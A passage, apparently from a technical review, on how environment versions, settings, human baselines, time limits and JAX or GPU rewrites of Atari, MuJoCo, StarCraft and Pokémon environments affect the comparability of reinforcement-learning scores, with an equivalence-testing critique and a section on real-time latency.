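| ALE/Breakout-v5, before February 2022 | 0.25 | 5 |
| ALE/Breakout-v5, since February 2022 | 0.25 | 4 |

These values come from Farama's current documentation, except the earlier v5 settings, which come from the Farama Foundation's *Atari* page for an older Gymnasium release. The two pages differ on Deterministic-v0, and the older one lists its sticky-action probability as 0. "Deterministic" refers to the fixed frame skip, so BreakoutDeterministic-v0 has random delays according to the current page's figures.

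The last two rows share a name but have different settings, because version 0.7.4 of the ALE changed v5's frame skip from five to four and its default action set from full to reduced. In Breakout, after the change, an agent chose among four actions 15 times a second instead of among 18 actions 12 times a second.

Suppose one team trains an agent on BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 using the usual wrapper with a frame skip of four, while another uses ALE/Breakout-v5 with its default settings. Both could truthfully report "Breakout, frame skip 4". But every new action starts at once in the v4 game, while a quarter of action changes in the v5 game start at least one frame late. If the second team also added the usual wrapper, forgetting that v5 already skips frames, its agent would hold each action for 16 frames and make fewer than four decisions a second.

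This difference appears across the field's standard software. SLM Lab's *Changelog* states that SLM Lab, a training library, follows v5, whereas most benchmarks, including those of the popular libraries CleanRL, SB3 and RL Zoo, use v4 without sticky actions. Farama reminds readers to check the setting before comparing training graphs.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

For years Gym ran Atari games on its own fork of the ALE, which lagged behind the official version. The official package replaced the fork in 2021, with release 0.7, but the v0 and v4 environment names stayed the same. A v4 score from 2019 and one from 2022 can therefore come from different emulator code.

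Release 0.7 also fixed some unintended randomness. Its announcement, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, explains that some games seed their random numbers from the console's state, which the ALE had not fully controlled. This affected 20 percent of the supported games to varying degrees. So the emulator was not quite deterministic, although Machado and colleagues had called it fully deterministic in 2018. In the affected games, a memorised sequence of moves might sometimes have failed even without sticky actions.

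Stella itself seems to have changed little. The release notes for versions 0.5.0 to 0.12.0, which cover June 2015 to May 2026, record maintenance of the ALE's own copy of Stella but no move to a newer Stella release. Release 0.7 removed Stella's debugger and cheat manager, corrected how one type of cartridge switches between memory banks, and fixed a controller-port bug in Surround, which the official ALE first supported in that release. The notes record no resulting score changes in games the ALE already supported.

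The game file can also differ. Breakout came out in regional versions for different television standards, which play similarly but can look very different on screen. Since release 0.7, the ALE's import tools have accepted only game files whose checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) is on a published list.

Later bugs have affected fewer cases. From September 2024 to February 2025, programs that called the ALE directly in C++ could send paddle movements with a strength of zero instead of one. Until May 2026, an agent using the newer continuous joystick controls got the wrong move when it steered down and left.

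### Human baselines

Papers often express Atari scores relative to a human player:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the usual scale, random play scores 0 percent and the human player 100 percent. The human scores usually come from the 2015 DQN paper, and Toromanoff and colleagues argue that those scores are a beginner's. They collected world records from the Twin Galaxies website for 58 of the 61 games they tested. The median record is about 4,400 percent and the mean 99,300 percent. The original Rainbow agent had a median of about 200 percent and a mean of 800 percent.

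In Breakout, random play scores 1.5 points, the usual human baseline is 30.5 and the human record is 864. On a scale where random play is 0 percent and the human score is 100 percent, an agent that averages 400 points gets 1,374 percent against the usual baseline but 46 percent against the record, so whether it counts as superhuman depends on which human score is used.

The mean of 99,300 percent is a poor guide to a typical game because more than three quarters of it comes from Video Pinball. The usual human score in that game is 17,668 points, only 12 percent above the 15,721 for random play, while the record is over 89 million, or about 4.6 million percent on the usual scale. The median is better evidence, and it is still 44 times the usual baseline.

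Comparing agents with records has its own weakness, because a record is the best game anyone submitted, often after hours of play, whereas an agent's score is an average over many games. An agent could therefore be better than nearly every human player and still score far below 100 percent. Toromanoff and colleagues also had to estimate a few records from other measures, such as the distance driven in the racing game Enduro.

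Toromanoff and colleagues used the record scale to measure how much the settings matter. With its original settings, Rainbow had a median of 4.20 percent and beat two records. They then trained their own version with sticky actions, all 18 buttons and no early ending at a lost life. Its median was 2.61 percent, and it beat one record. The difference of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under matched conditions.

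The comparison doesn't show how much each setting contributed. It also probably overstates their combined effect, because the original study reported scores for the best version of the agent found during training, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged scores over 100 consecutive training games. Their retrained Rainbow was also a new implementation, though they checked it against the original on some games.

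### Time limits

A console game lasts until the player loses, but most researchers stop it after 30 minutes (108,000 frames), and Machado and colleagues stopped it after five. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows steadily with time, so 30 minutes yields about six times as many points as five. When agents all survive until the limit, their scores can hardly differ. Toromanoff and colleagues found that this was why three agents had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. They also concluded that a published score of 2,311,815 in Atlantis was almost certainly a mistake, because it seems impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes.

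They scored Rainbow and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under three limits, as percentages on the record scale:

| Limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35 | 2.61 | 14.86 | 17.62 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61 | 2.81 | 17.09 | 20.18 |
| None | 2.83 | 3.13 | 24.54 | 30.89 |

Rainbow-IQN scores higher than Rainbow in every row, but comparing across rows can hide this. Rainbow-IQN's median with a five-minute limit equals Rainbow's with a 30-minute limit, and Rainbow's median without a limit is slightly higher than Rainbow-IQN's with a 30-minute limit.

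The means in the last row also depend on how unfinished games were scored. Toromanoff and colleagues counted any game still being played after 100 hours as 200 percent of the record. Rainbow-IQN reached that limit in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, and those three games contribute 10.3 percentage points of its 30.89 percent mean.

The ALE's designers originally included the limit because some games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent may learn never to serve. Emulator bugs can also freeze a game. In BattleZone, more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor finished the game. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore proposed ending a game after five minutes without any reward and otherwise letting it run, up to a practical maximum of 100 hours.

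Long games of Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender can also produce misleading scores, because the score counter returns to zero after its maximum. In Asterix, the ALE reports this as a loss of a million points. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points would get a score of 50,000, well below the score of a weaker agent that dies at 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring any single reward below −1,000, because they found no genuine reward that low in their 61 games.

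In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) extended the world records to all 57 games in a widely used set but wanted to keep the 30-minute limit. Fan argues that without it some agents would loop forever, as in Kangaroo, and that a limit rewards agents for scoring quickly. The first argument is a fair objection to the five-minute rule, which catches only loops that earn nothing. Toromanoff and colleagues themselves saw agents repeatedly collect the same small bonus in Bank Heist, Kangaroo and several other games. But a 30-minute limit is poorly suited to comparing agents with world records, many of which took people several hours to set.

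Fan found that the best agents of 2021 left at least 35 of the 57 records unbroken. One of them, Agent57, had beaten the usual human baseline in every game after training on the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play. Its mean on the record scale was 126 percent. GDI, an agent that Fan helped to develop, reached 154 percent. Both means exceed 100 percent, even though most records were unbroken, because a few very high scores outweigh many low ones.

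### Simulated robots

Gym's robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the robot models date from about 2012 and are unrealistic compared with actual robots. Researchers use the tasks as standard test problems, so a score is mainly useful for comparing it with other scores on the same task.

Ant is a four-legged robot that gets a reward for moving forward and a small penalty for large contact forces, such as those from hitting the ground hard. In versions v2 and v3, the agent observes 111 numbers, 84 of which describe contact forces. The user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that all 84 were always zero, even though the robot was touching the ground. An upgrade to MuJoCo 2.0 caused the problem, which also affected the two-legged Humanoid.

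The zero forces gave the agent less information but also removed the penalty from its reward, so the upgrade could raise or lower results. In the bug discussion, one user argued that comparisons between algorithms remained valid if both used the same MuJoCo version. Another worried that algorithm X might beat Y under the old version and lose under the new one. Both could be right, because the algorithm that wins a fair comparison in one version may not win in another.

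Later versions changed the task again, as the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page records:

| Ant version | Numbers observed | Contact forces | Contact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 and v3 with MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111 | Observed | Applied |
| v2 and v3 with MuJoCo 2.0 | 111 | Always zero | Always zero |
| v4, default settings | 27 | Left out | Left out |
| v5, default settings | 105 | Observed | Applied |

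Ant-v5 has six fewer observed numbers than Ant-v3 because it leaves out the forces on a fixed background body, which were always zero. Even the name "Ant-v5" is ambiguous across libraries, since EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page lists it with 27 observed numbers.

Version 5 also corrected several reward errors. In Ant and Humanoid, the robot gets a bonus for every step it stays "healthy", roughly meaning that its body stays within a certain range of heights. Earlier versions also gave the bonus for the step on which the robot fell. An episode normally ends at that point, so the error added at most 1 point per episode in Ant and 5 in Humanoid. It still slightly weakened the incentive to stay upright, and Farama reports that the correction led to faster learning. Another bug had kept the contact penalty at zero in Humanoid-v4. Version 5 also fixed a mismatch in one walking robot's feet by raising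 the friction of the right foot from 0.9 to 1.9, the same as the left.

Those corrections came with a new version number, but Gym 0.21 had earlier slightly altered the robot in Humanoid-v2 and v3 without changing their version numbers. The Farama Foundation warns on its *Humanoid* page that training results from before and after that change are not comparable. An engine upgrade can also break a task whose own code has not changed. In a GitHub discussion, a user found that collisions in one Gymnasium task had stopped working from MuJoCo 3.0.0 onwards. MuJoCo's developers attributed this to the task's robot model, not a fault in the engine.

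### StarCraft and Minecraft

Publishers' updates to commercial games are another source of change. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. An update can alter the units, the opponent or both. SMAC's developers produced their original results with version 4.6.2 and warn that performance is not always comparable between versions. Many later papers used version 4.10, so a win rate from the original paper is not a safe baseline for them.

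Some researchers deliberately change a game to make it learnable. In Minecraft, a player breaks a block by holding down a button, and letting go loses the progress. Breaking a log by hand takes three seconds, or 60 steps at the game's 20 steps a second. Dreamer, a learning agent, draws each action at random from its policy. If it chose "attack" with 95 percent probability at every step, it would attack 60 times in a row on only about 5 percent of attempts (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Dreamer's developers therefore made blocks break faster.

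The change removes a difficulty that people barely notice, and the agent still has to learn the rest of the game, such as finding ore and crafting tools in the right order. But the change also saves time on every block, so Dreamer's results are not directly comparable with those of agents that play at normal speed.

### What a report must state

An environment's name and version are not enough to reproduce a score. For an Atari result, a reader also needs:

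- the version of the ALE, the checksum of the game file, and the game's mode and difficulty (Breakout alone has 12 modes and two difficulty levels);
- the sticky-action probability, the total frame skip after all wrappers, and the action set;
- the image processing, including the resizing method and the software that does it;
- the treatment of rewards, lost lives and start buttons, in training and in testing;
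- the time limit, any rule for stuck games, and the treatment of score counters that return to zero;
- the amount of training in frames, including skipped ones, since 200 million frames at a frame skip of four are only 50 million decisions;
- the number of training runs, and whether the score is an average during training or the best version of the agent;
- the raw score in each game, along with the random and human scores used to normalise it.

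Raw scores let a later reader switch from one human baseline to another, as Toromanoff and colleagues did with Rainbow. For a robot task, the list of reported settings should include the versions of the physics engine and its Python interface, the robot model, and every term in the reward. For a commercial game, it should include the exact build and any changed rules. Publishing the code helps only if the code pins every package version, because the same line that creates ALE/Breakout-v5 produced a different task before February 2022.

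## Games and physics engines rewritten from scratch

Settings can create several variants of an Atari game, but the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) always runs the program from the cartridge. In a rewrite, programmers or, more recently, AI coding agents replace that program with new code.

### Why graphics processors need new code

Developers usually rewrite a game or physics engine to make it run faster. A graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of calculations at once, provided that they all follow the same instructions, which makes it poorly suited to emulation. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation* (Dalton and Frosio, 2019) reports this problem with CuLE, a GPU emulator that ran the original Atari programs. CuLE was fastest at the start of a run, when all its copies of a game were in similar states, and slowed down as the games diverged and needed different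 instructions. Emulation on an ordinary processor did not show this early peak in speed.

CuLE kept the original rules, but no one maintains it now. Delfosse and colleagues wanted to compare JAXtari's speed with CuLE's but couldn't get CuLE to run, because it depends on obsolete versions of other software and fails to compile with current tools.

Most rewrites use JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs. They replace conditional branches with calculations that every copy of the environment performs. In the Pokémon translation by Karten and colleagues, the GPU calculates the effects of all 1,370 moves at every step and keeps only the result it needs. This would waste a lot of computation in a single battle, but it is worthwhile when 65,000 battles run together.

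JAX also requires arrays of a fixed size. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) rewrote a collection of multi-agent games in JAX, so the number of agents cannot change during an episode. An agent that dies early keeps submitting dummy actions until the end. The rewrite's speed depends heavily on running many games at once. In one simple task, where dots spread out over a plane, the original ran 83,000 steps a second. A single copy of the rewrite ran 5,500, and 10,000 copies together reached 40 million.

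JAXtari's 15 benchmark games all run at more than a million steps a second, while the fastest ordinary emulator that Delfosse and colleagues tested peaked at 360,000. New source code is also easier to edit than a cartridge. In Kangaroo, for example, a researcher can move the ladders, whose positions the original game doesn't keep in its working memory.

### What the new code leaves out

A rewritten game often generates random numbers differently from the original. JAXtari uses JAX's generator instead of the original Atari games' methods, so the same seed does not produce the same enemies in both versions. This means the two versions can't be compared frame by frame by starting them from the same seed.

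JAXtari also changes how objects move. The original Atari games tracked fractions of a pixel with whole-number counters tied to the lines of the television picture. JAXtari updates positions as decimal numbers, which is easier to do for thousands of games at once. As a result, an object can arrive a frame early or late, and a near miss can become a hit. Delfosse and colleagues accept that small differences in timing, collisions and rare situations may remain. They also left out the original cartridges' game modes and difficulty switches.

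A rewritten game can also look different from the original. The usual Atari pipeline draws the full screen and then shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. JAXtari shrinks each object's image once, at the start, and assembles the small picture directly, which can put edges on different pixels. It also doesn't include Atari's artwork, so people without a licence for the original games can use plain coloured rectangles instead. Two laboratories training on "JAXtari Pong" could therefore show their agents different images. This matters because trained agents can be very sensitive to appearance. When Delfosse and colleagues swapped objects' images after training, without changing how the game played, the scores of agents that learned from pixels collapsed in several games.

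SMAX, one of the games in JaxMARL, departs much further from its original. It imitates the StarCraft II battles of SMAC, but units are discs on a plane, and the code moves them first and then pushes apart any that overlap. The other main differences are:

| | SMAC | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Walks to a fixed place and attacks what it meets | Searches for enemies |
| Order of actions | Random | Some actions are simultaneous, so a battle can end in a draw |
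| Recovery | Zerg units regain 0.38 health a second; Protoss units have shields | No recovery; Protoss units have extra health instead of shields |
| Missing units | None | Medivac, colossus and baneling |
| Reward for damaging enemies | Grows with the number of units | Always half of the total |

The difference in reward rules alone makes SMAC and SMAX scores hard to compare. In SMAC's battle of 27 marines against 30, an agent that acts at random earns about 10 of the 20 available points, because almost all the reward is for damage. In SMAX, half of the reward always depends on winning.

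Rutherford and colleagues think the missing health and shield recovery matters little, since health returns slowly and shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat. This argument is sensible, but it rests on the game's rules rather than a measurement. They also consider SMAX's opponent an improvement because an agent could always win half its battles by copying it exactly, so a win rate below 50 percent would show a failure to learn. This reasoning works when the two sides are equal, but not when 27 marines face 30.

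The JaxMARL paper rightly calls SMAX and SMAC different environments, though it reports some similarity between their learning curves. A win rate in SMAX measures performance only in SMAX, and agents that do well against its more active opponent may not be the ones that do best in StarCraft.

### JAXtari: checking the code against the manual

Delfosse and colleagues aimed for learning parity and checked each game in four stages:

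1. A language-model agent reads the Farama Foundation's documentation and the original Atari manuals. It writes a specification of the buttons, the moving objects, the scoring and the ways a game can end.
2. Another agent compares the code with the specification in both directions. It looks for rules that the code lacks, and for code that corresponds to no written rule.
3. People check the matches. Where the code does something that the manuals don't mention, they play the original and the rewrite side by side to see whether the original does it too.
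4. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, trains in both versions with the same settings, and the researchers compare the learning curves.

The worked example is Frostbite, where the player jumps across ice floes to collect the 15 blocks of an igloo. Pressing fire reverses the direction of a floe but removes one block. The auditing agent noticed that reversals in the rewrite no longer removed a block once the igloo was complete, an exception the specification didn't mention. A person then played the original and found the same exception.

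That catch depended on the programmers already knowing about the exception. If they hadn't, the rewrite would have kept penalizing reversals and still matched the specification perfectly. The audit can find a written rule missing from the code, or code without a written rule, but not a quirk missing from both. Side-by-side play might reveal such a quirk by luck, and learning curves would reveal it only if it changed the scores noticeably. These checks are too weak to support the claim by Delfosse and colleagues that the process guarantees learning parity.

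The 15 games in the training comparison include Pong, Breakout, and racing, shooting and exploration games, but no board or gambling games. PPO agents trained for 10 million steps in each version, without sticky actions. Their learning curves were broadly similar, and they found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The shared shortcuts are fairly strong evidence of fidelity for those two games, because a shortcut often depends on small details of the rules.

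The comparison used only PPO, so it can't show whether two algorithms would rank in the same order in JAXtari as in the ALE.

Delfosse and colleagues warn against using JAXtari in place of the emulator, so an agent trained for 100 million steps in JAXtari should be compared with a baseline that was also run in JAXtari. The rewrite seems well suited to experiments run entirely in it, such as training an agent and then testing it on altered rules. Training and testing then use the same code, so any difference from the original game affects both.

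### Step-by-step equivalence

Karten and colleagues set themselves the strictest standard, an exact match at every step. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the code. People supplied the prompts and designed the tests, which come in four levels:

- Component tests check one function at a time, for example the effect of a single Pokémon move.
- Interaction tests check that several functions give correct results together.
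- Matched-seed rollouts run whole episodes in both versions with the same seed and the same actions, and compare every step.
- Policy transfer tests train a policy in one version and compare its scores in both, then repeat the test with a policy trained in the other version.

When a test fails, the coding agent repairs the code and runs the tests again. The method covered five environments:

| Rewrite | Reference | Lines of code, reference → rewrite | Component tests | Interaction tests | Speed-up |
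|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmuRust | PyBoy, a Game Boy emulator | 26,000 → 2,500 | 32 | 12 | 1.4× |
| PokeJAX | Pokémon Showdown | 100,000 → 55,000 | 1,890 | 670 | about 23,000× |
| HalfCheetah | Robot task in MuJoCo | 245 → 1,200 | 48 | 12 | 37× |
| TCGJax | Python version of a Pokémon card game | 29,000 → 4,200 | 20 | 24 | 5.1× |
| Pong | An already fast version in C | 225 → 318 | 6 | 3 | 31× |

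The HalfCheetah speed-up is relative to a single ordinary process. The rewrite was only 1.04 times as fast as MJX, Google's GPU version of MuJoCo. The HalfCheetah reference has few lines of code because it uses MuJoCo for the physics, whereas the rewrite contains its own physics code.

Karten and colleagues extracted the rules of the card game Pokémon TCG Pocket from web pages, built a Python version from them, and translated that into JAX. An early attempt used rules from a different card game until the tests and a check of the rules exposed the mistake. Neither version was compared step by step with the game on people's phones, so the JAX code can match the Python code exactly and still differ from the original game.

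In the Pokémon translation, component tests found 68 percent of the bugs, interaction tests 24 percent and rollouts 8 percent. Rollouts run only after the earlier tests have removed most of the bugs, so their low share doesn't mean they are poor at finding them.

To see whether the earlier tests were necessary, the researchers had the agent translate HalfCheetah using only rollout tests. It failed after 42 attempts in 35 minutes. HalfCheetah has seven rigid parts that push and pull on one another, so an error in any force soon disrupts the whole robot's motion. The rollout tests showed that the two robots' movements had diverged, but not why. One error was a wrong sign in the Coriolis force, which arises when connected parts rotate. The agent responded by reorganising the code and adding patches for stability. Component tests located such errors immediately by checking basic properties, such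 as whether the matrix describing the robot's mass is symmetric.

With all the levels, Karten and colleagues report success after five iterations, at a cost of $0.82. Elsewhere they give totals of 20 iterations and $3.26 for the HalfCheetah translation, which went through four methods of calculating contact forces. The lower figures are a quarter of these totals, so they may be averages per method. If so, it is fairer to compare the 42 failed iterations with the 20 that led to a working translation. The extra levels made little difference for Pong, which took 15 iterations with rollouts alone and 13 with the full set. Each condition seems to have been run only once, so the ratios are rough, but the explanation for the HalfCheetah failure is convincing.

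Matched-seed rollouts can also miss rare differences. In Pokémon, Karten and colleagues found no new kind of bug after the 47th of their 100 episodes. If the two versions differ in 1 percent of episodes, a sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. If they differ in one episode in a thousand, that chance is about 90 percent. The Pokémon rewrite also omits some modules for rare rules, so it can't exactly match the original in battles that need them.

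For HalfCheetah, the limit of 0.001 applies to each calculation of the robot's position. One action lasts five physics steps, and the tolerance for the accumulated motion is 1.0. Karten and colleagues attribute the difference to small numerical errors that build up. That is plausible, but a modest mistake in the forces could also stay within a limit of 1.0.

Such rollouts do not suit environments that depend on databases or network calls, so evaluators of online services compare recorded responses instead.

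### Policy transfer and the two one-sided tests

A transfer test checks whether the remaining differences between the rewrite and the original affect a trained agent. Scores vary between training runs, so the researchers need a rule for deciding when two averages are close enough. An ordinary t-test is unsuitable because it tests for a difference and usually detects none when scores are few or noisy, so a careless experiment would make almost any rewrite look equivalent.

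The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, puts the burden the other way round. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large. If d is the difference between the observed averages and SE is its standard error, the two test statistics are:

t₁ = (Δ − d) / SE

t₂ = (Δ + d) / SE

Both test statistics must exceed a critical value to rule out true differences above Δ or below −Δ. That value is about 1.73 for ten independent scores in each version at the usual 5 percent significance level.

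Pong passes easily. Ten policies trained in the C version averaged 28.01 points in one version and 28.04 in the other, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.29. The margin was 1.0. The standard error is

√(0.28²/10 + 0.29²/10) ≈ 0.13

and the smaller statistic is (1.0 − 0.03)/0.13, or about 7.6.

The HalfCheetah policies trained in the rewrite averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in MJX. Passing the equivalence test requires evidence that the true difference is less than the margin of 100, but the observed difference is 107. The numerator of the test statistic is therefore 100 − 107 = −7, so the statistic is negative whatever the standard error and can't exceed the required 1.73. The p-value is above 0.5, and passing requires less than 0.05.

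Even so, the May 2026 version of the paper marks this comparison as equivalent, along with the other nine. The following table gives the smaller statistic for each, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations as if the scores in the two versions were independent:

| Environment | Trained in | Score in rewrite | Score in reference | Margin | Smaller statistic (must exceed 1.73) |
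|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Reference | 28.01 | 28.04 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Pong | Rewrite | 28.23 | 28.22 | 1.0 | 11.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Reference | 1,398 | 1,389 | 100 | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Rewrite | 1,026 | 1,133 | 100 | −0.03 |
| EmuRust | Reference | 12.01 | 11.99 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| EmuRust | Rewrite | 12.06 | 12.06 | 0.5 | over 100 |
| PokeJAX | Reference | 31.3% | 31.3% | 2 points | 6.4 |
| PokeJAX | Rewrite | 40.6% | 40.6% | 2 points | 14.9 |
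| TCGJax | Reference | 57.5% | 54.3% | 5 points | 0.8 |
| TCGJax | Rewrite | 58.3% | 55.8% | 5 points | 1.1 |

Six comparisons pass clearly. Three others could pass with a paired test, which measures how much each policy's score changes between versions. Pairing makes sense because the same ten policies play in both versions, and a policy that does well in one probably does well in the other. For the HalfCheetah policies trained in MJX to pass, their scores in the two engines would need a correlation of at least 0.95. In the card game, the correlation would need to be about 0.8 for one set of policies and 0.7 for the other.

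Pairing can't make the HalfCheetah policies trained in the rewrite pass the comparison, because it shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the difference of 107. Either there is a mistake in the published averages or margin, or the policies failed the comparison and the tick marking them as passing is wrong.

A failed TOST doesn't show that the physics differs. These policies' scores had standard deviations of 636 and 562, so if the scores are independent, the standard error is about 268 and a difference of 107 could easily be chance. The experiment was too noisy for its margin. Even if the engines were identical, an unpaired test of policies as variable as those trained in MJX would need more than 400 policies per engine for an 80 percent chance of passing. For HalfCheetah, the evidence for equivalence therefore comes mainly from the component tests and rollouts.

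Each policy won exactly as often in the Pokémon rewrite as in Showdown, so the rewrite looks excellent for testing policies. But policies trained in the rewrite won 40.6 percent of their battles against a scripted opponent, while those trained in Showdown won 31.3 percent. Karten and colleagues define the gap between two simulators as the difference in policy quality that comes from training in one instead of the other. By that definition, the gap is 9.3 points, more than four times the margin. Their test didn't measure this gap because it compared the same policy in both simulators.

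Differences in the rules are unlikely to be the cause, because the scores match so exactly. Training ran at 681 steps a second in Showdown, compared with about 15 million in the rewrite, and the amount of experience or the way the software collected it may have differed. Two versions can give the same policy the same score and still produce policies of different quality when used for training.

### Transfer between physics engines

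Developers who translate a game can aim for identical results, but developers of separate physics engines generally can't, because each engine approximates contact and friction differently. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system of the same name that works with two engines, MotrixSim and the MuJoCo-based MuJoCoUni. The researchers tested how much the differences between engines matter for a simulated humanoid robot called G1. For each of four tasks, they trained one policy in each engine and ran it for 100 episodes in both, without further training.

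| Task | Trained in | Return, own engine → other | Success, own engine → other | Joint error, own engine → other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | MotrixSim | 408.4 → 405.5 | 100% → 100% | n/a |
| Walking on flat ground | MuJoCoUni | 354.4 → 354.0 | 100% → 100% | n/a |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 45.3 → 45.2 | 100% → 100% | 2.17 → 2.19 cm |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 45.4 → 45.3 | 100% → 100% | 1.97 → 2.04 cm |
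| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 45.8 → 42.3 | 100% → 92% | 5.15 → 5.68 cm |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 32.6 → 32.0 | 97% → 91% | 5.19 → 5.32 cm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 84.5 → 79.5 | 100% → 100% | 4.47 → 5.96 cm |
| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 80.6 → 77.4 | 100% → 100% | 4.31 → 6.20 cm |

Joint error is the average distance between the robot's joints and the motion it should copy, so it doesn't apply to walking. Returns are comparable only within a row, because the reward rules depended on the training engine.

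Walking and dancing carried over almost perfectly, but the shuttle run failed more often. The rise from zero failures to eight in 100 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.007), while the rise from three to nine could be. Success rates alone would not have revealed the difference between the engines on the wall flip. Every episode counted as a success in both, because success only meant finishing without an early stop, but the joint error rose by a third for one policy and by 44 percent for the other.

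Jia and colleagues consider the changes small and conclude that the policies generalise across the engines. That is mostly fair for these eight policies, but another policy for the same task might depend more on a detail that differs between engines. UniLab can also vary a robot's mass, friction and motor strength during training, and a policy trained to tolerate such variation can transfer well even between engines whose physics differ. The test also compares the engines only with each other, so when a policy does worse in one of them, the result doesn't show which engine is closer to a real robot.

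G1's policies moved between two engines with modest losses in performance. These results qualify the view of Delfosse and colleagues that trained policies are too brittle to move between independently written simulators. But G1's policies received measurements of the robot's body, whereas most Atari agents receive images, and a slight change in an image can make an agent perform worse if it never saw that change in training.

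Brax, an older physics library in JAX, had four interchangeable physics back-ends at the time of *SPO* (2024), a paper on a planning algorithm, which reports that results from one back-end were not comparable with results from another. Brax's Ant robot returns 27 numbers, as many as Gymnasium's Ant-v4, but the physics may still differ. Rutherford and colleagues built multi-agent robot tasks on Brax and advise against comparing scores with the MuJoCo versions, although learning looked broadly similar. A score for Ant in Brax needs to be reported with the name of the back-end, just as a MuJoCo score needs a release number.

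### Why strong policies make better tests

Running an agent in both versions can reveal a gap only in situations the agent reaches. In Frostbite, for example, landing on a white ice floe earns 10 points multiplied by the level, capped at 90 points from level 9 onwards. If a programmer forgot the cap, the rewrite would award the right points on the first nine levels but 100 instead of 90 on the tenth. An agent that always dies on the third level would get identical scores for its floes in both versions, no matter how many episodes it played.

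Karten and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the transfer test as better policies become available. That applies to their own Pokémon result, since the policies they tested lost about six in ten battles to a scripted opponent. Those policies may rarely have played the combinations of moves that only a skilled player would set up, and random actions in a rollout are unlikely to produce them either.

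Rutherford and colleagues dealt with the problem better in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They took 10,000 action sequences that trained agents had played in the original program and replayed them in the rewrite, which produced the same states and final scores. The trained agents also scored about as well in the rewrite as in the original. In the cooking game Overcooked, they tested a policy in both versions at regular intervals during training, so the comparison covered early mistakes as well as competent play. For the dots on a plane, they used 1,000 episodes of random actions and required every observation and reward to agree within 0.0001. That limit is strict, but dots moving at random seldom make the coordinated movements that the tasks are meant to teach.

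Better-trained agents can also reach parts of a game that an earlier comparison with the original didn't cover. In JAXtari's version of Seaquest, PPO scored over 150,000 points after 100 million steps, but the comparison with the ALE covered only 10 million. The agent may have become very good at Seaquest, or it may have reached a part of the game where the rewrite is easier than the original, perhaps because of a bug that awards points. Training in the ALE for 100 million steps would help show which happened, but it would take much longer than the 43 minutes it took in JAXtari.

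## Environments that wait for the agent

A rewrite can match its original at every step and still differ in what happens between steps. In the reset-and-step loop that Gymnasium standardised, nothing moves until the agent sends an action. The ball in Breakout stays still whether the agent takes a millisecond or an hour to choose, while on a console it keeps moving. This convention suits chess, where the original also waits for the player, but it removes part of the difficulty of an action game.

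### What the pause hides

John Carmack, the programmer of Doom who now works on reinforcement learning, complains in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that "reality is not a turn based game". An agent in the real world can act only as often as its computer can run the policy, and each action takes effect some time after the observation that prompted it.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, put numbers on the second problem. Suppose the agent observes the game at time tₒ, responds at tᵣ, and the game applies the action at tₐ. Then:

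response latency = tᵣ − tₒ

action age = tₐ − tₒ

Action age can be longer, because a response may have to wait for the game's next tick. In one of their Snake episodes, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, and a left turn was safe at tick 201. The model chose left, but its response took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down, and the turn led it into a fatal decoy at tick 203. The same answer would have been a good move if the game had paused. Sticky actions only crudely approximate this kind of delay.

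How much a delay lowers scores depends partly on the learning algorithm. According to Carmack, most older algorithms that learn without predicting the game's next state still work fairly well, though their scores fall quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. He says many of the newer, more efficient algorithms perform very poorly because their internal predictions assume that every action takes effect immediately. Carmack gives no scores, but the claim is easy to check because a "delay line" that holds back each action for a few frames takes only a couple of lines of code.

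### A robot at the joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig that removes the pause. Three servo motors move an unmodified Atari joystick and press its fire button. A camera films a five-inch screen, and a desktop computer runs the learning agent. The screen is part of the Devbox, a small Raspberry Pi computer that runs the ALE at 60 frames a second whether or not the agent has chosen an action. Square markers beside the picture signal rewards of 1, 0 or −1, so the agent gets all its information through the camera.

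An earlier version of the rig used an Atari 2600+, a modern console that itself relies on emulation. Carmack, who worked on both versions, found that the hardest part was reading the score reliably from the screen. The Devbox avoids this problem by displaying the reward as a marker. But with the Devbox, the game is still the ALE's, so the experiments isolate timing, sensing and physical movement and don't compare the ALE with console hardware.

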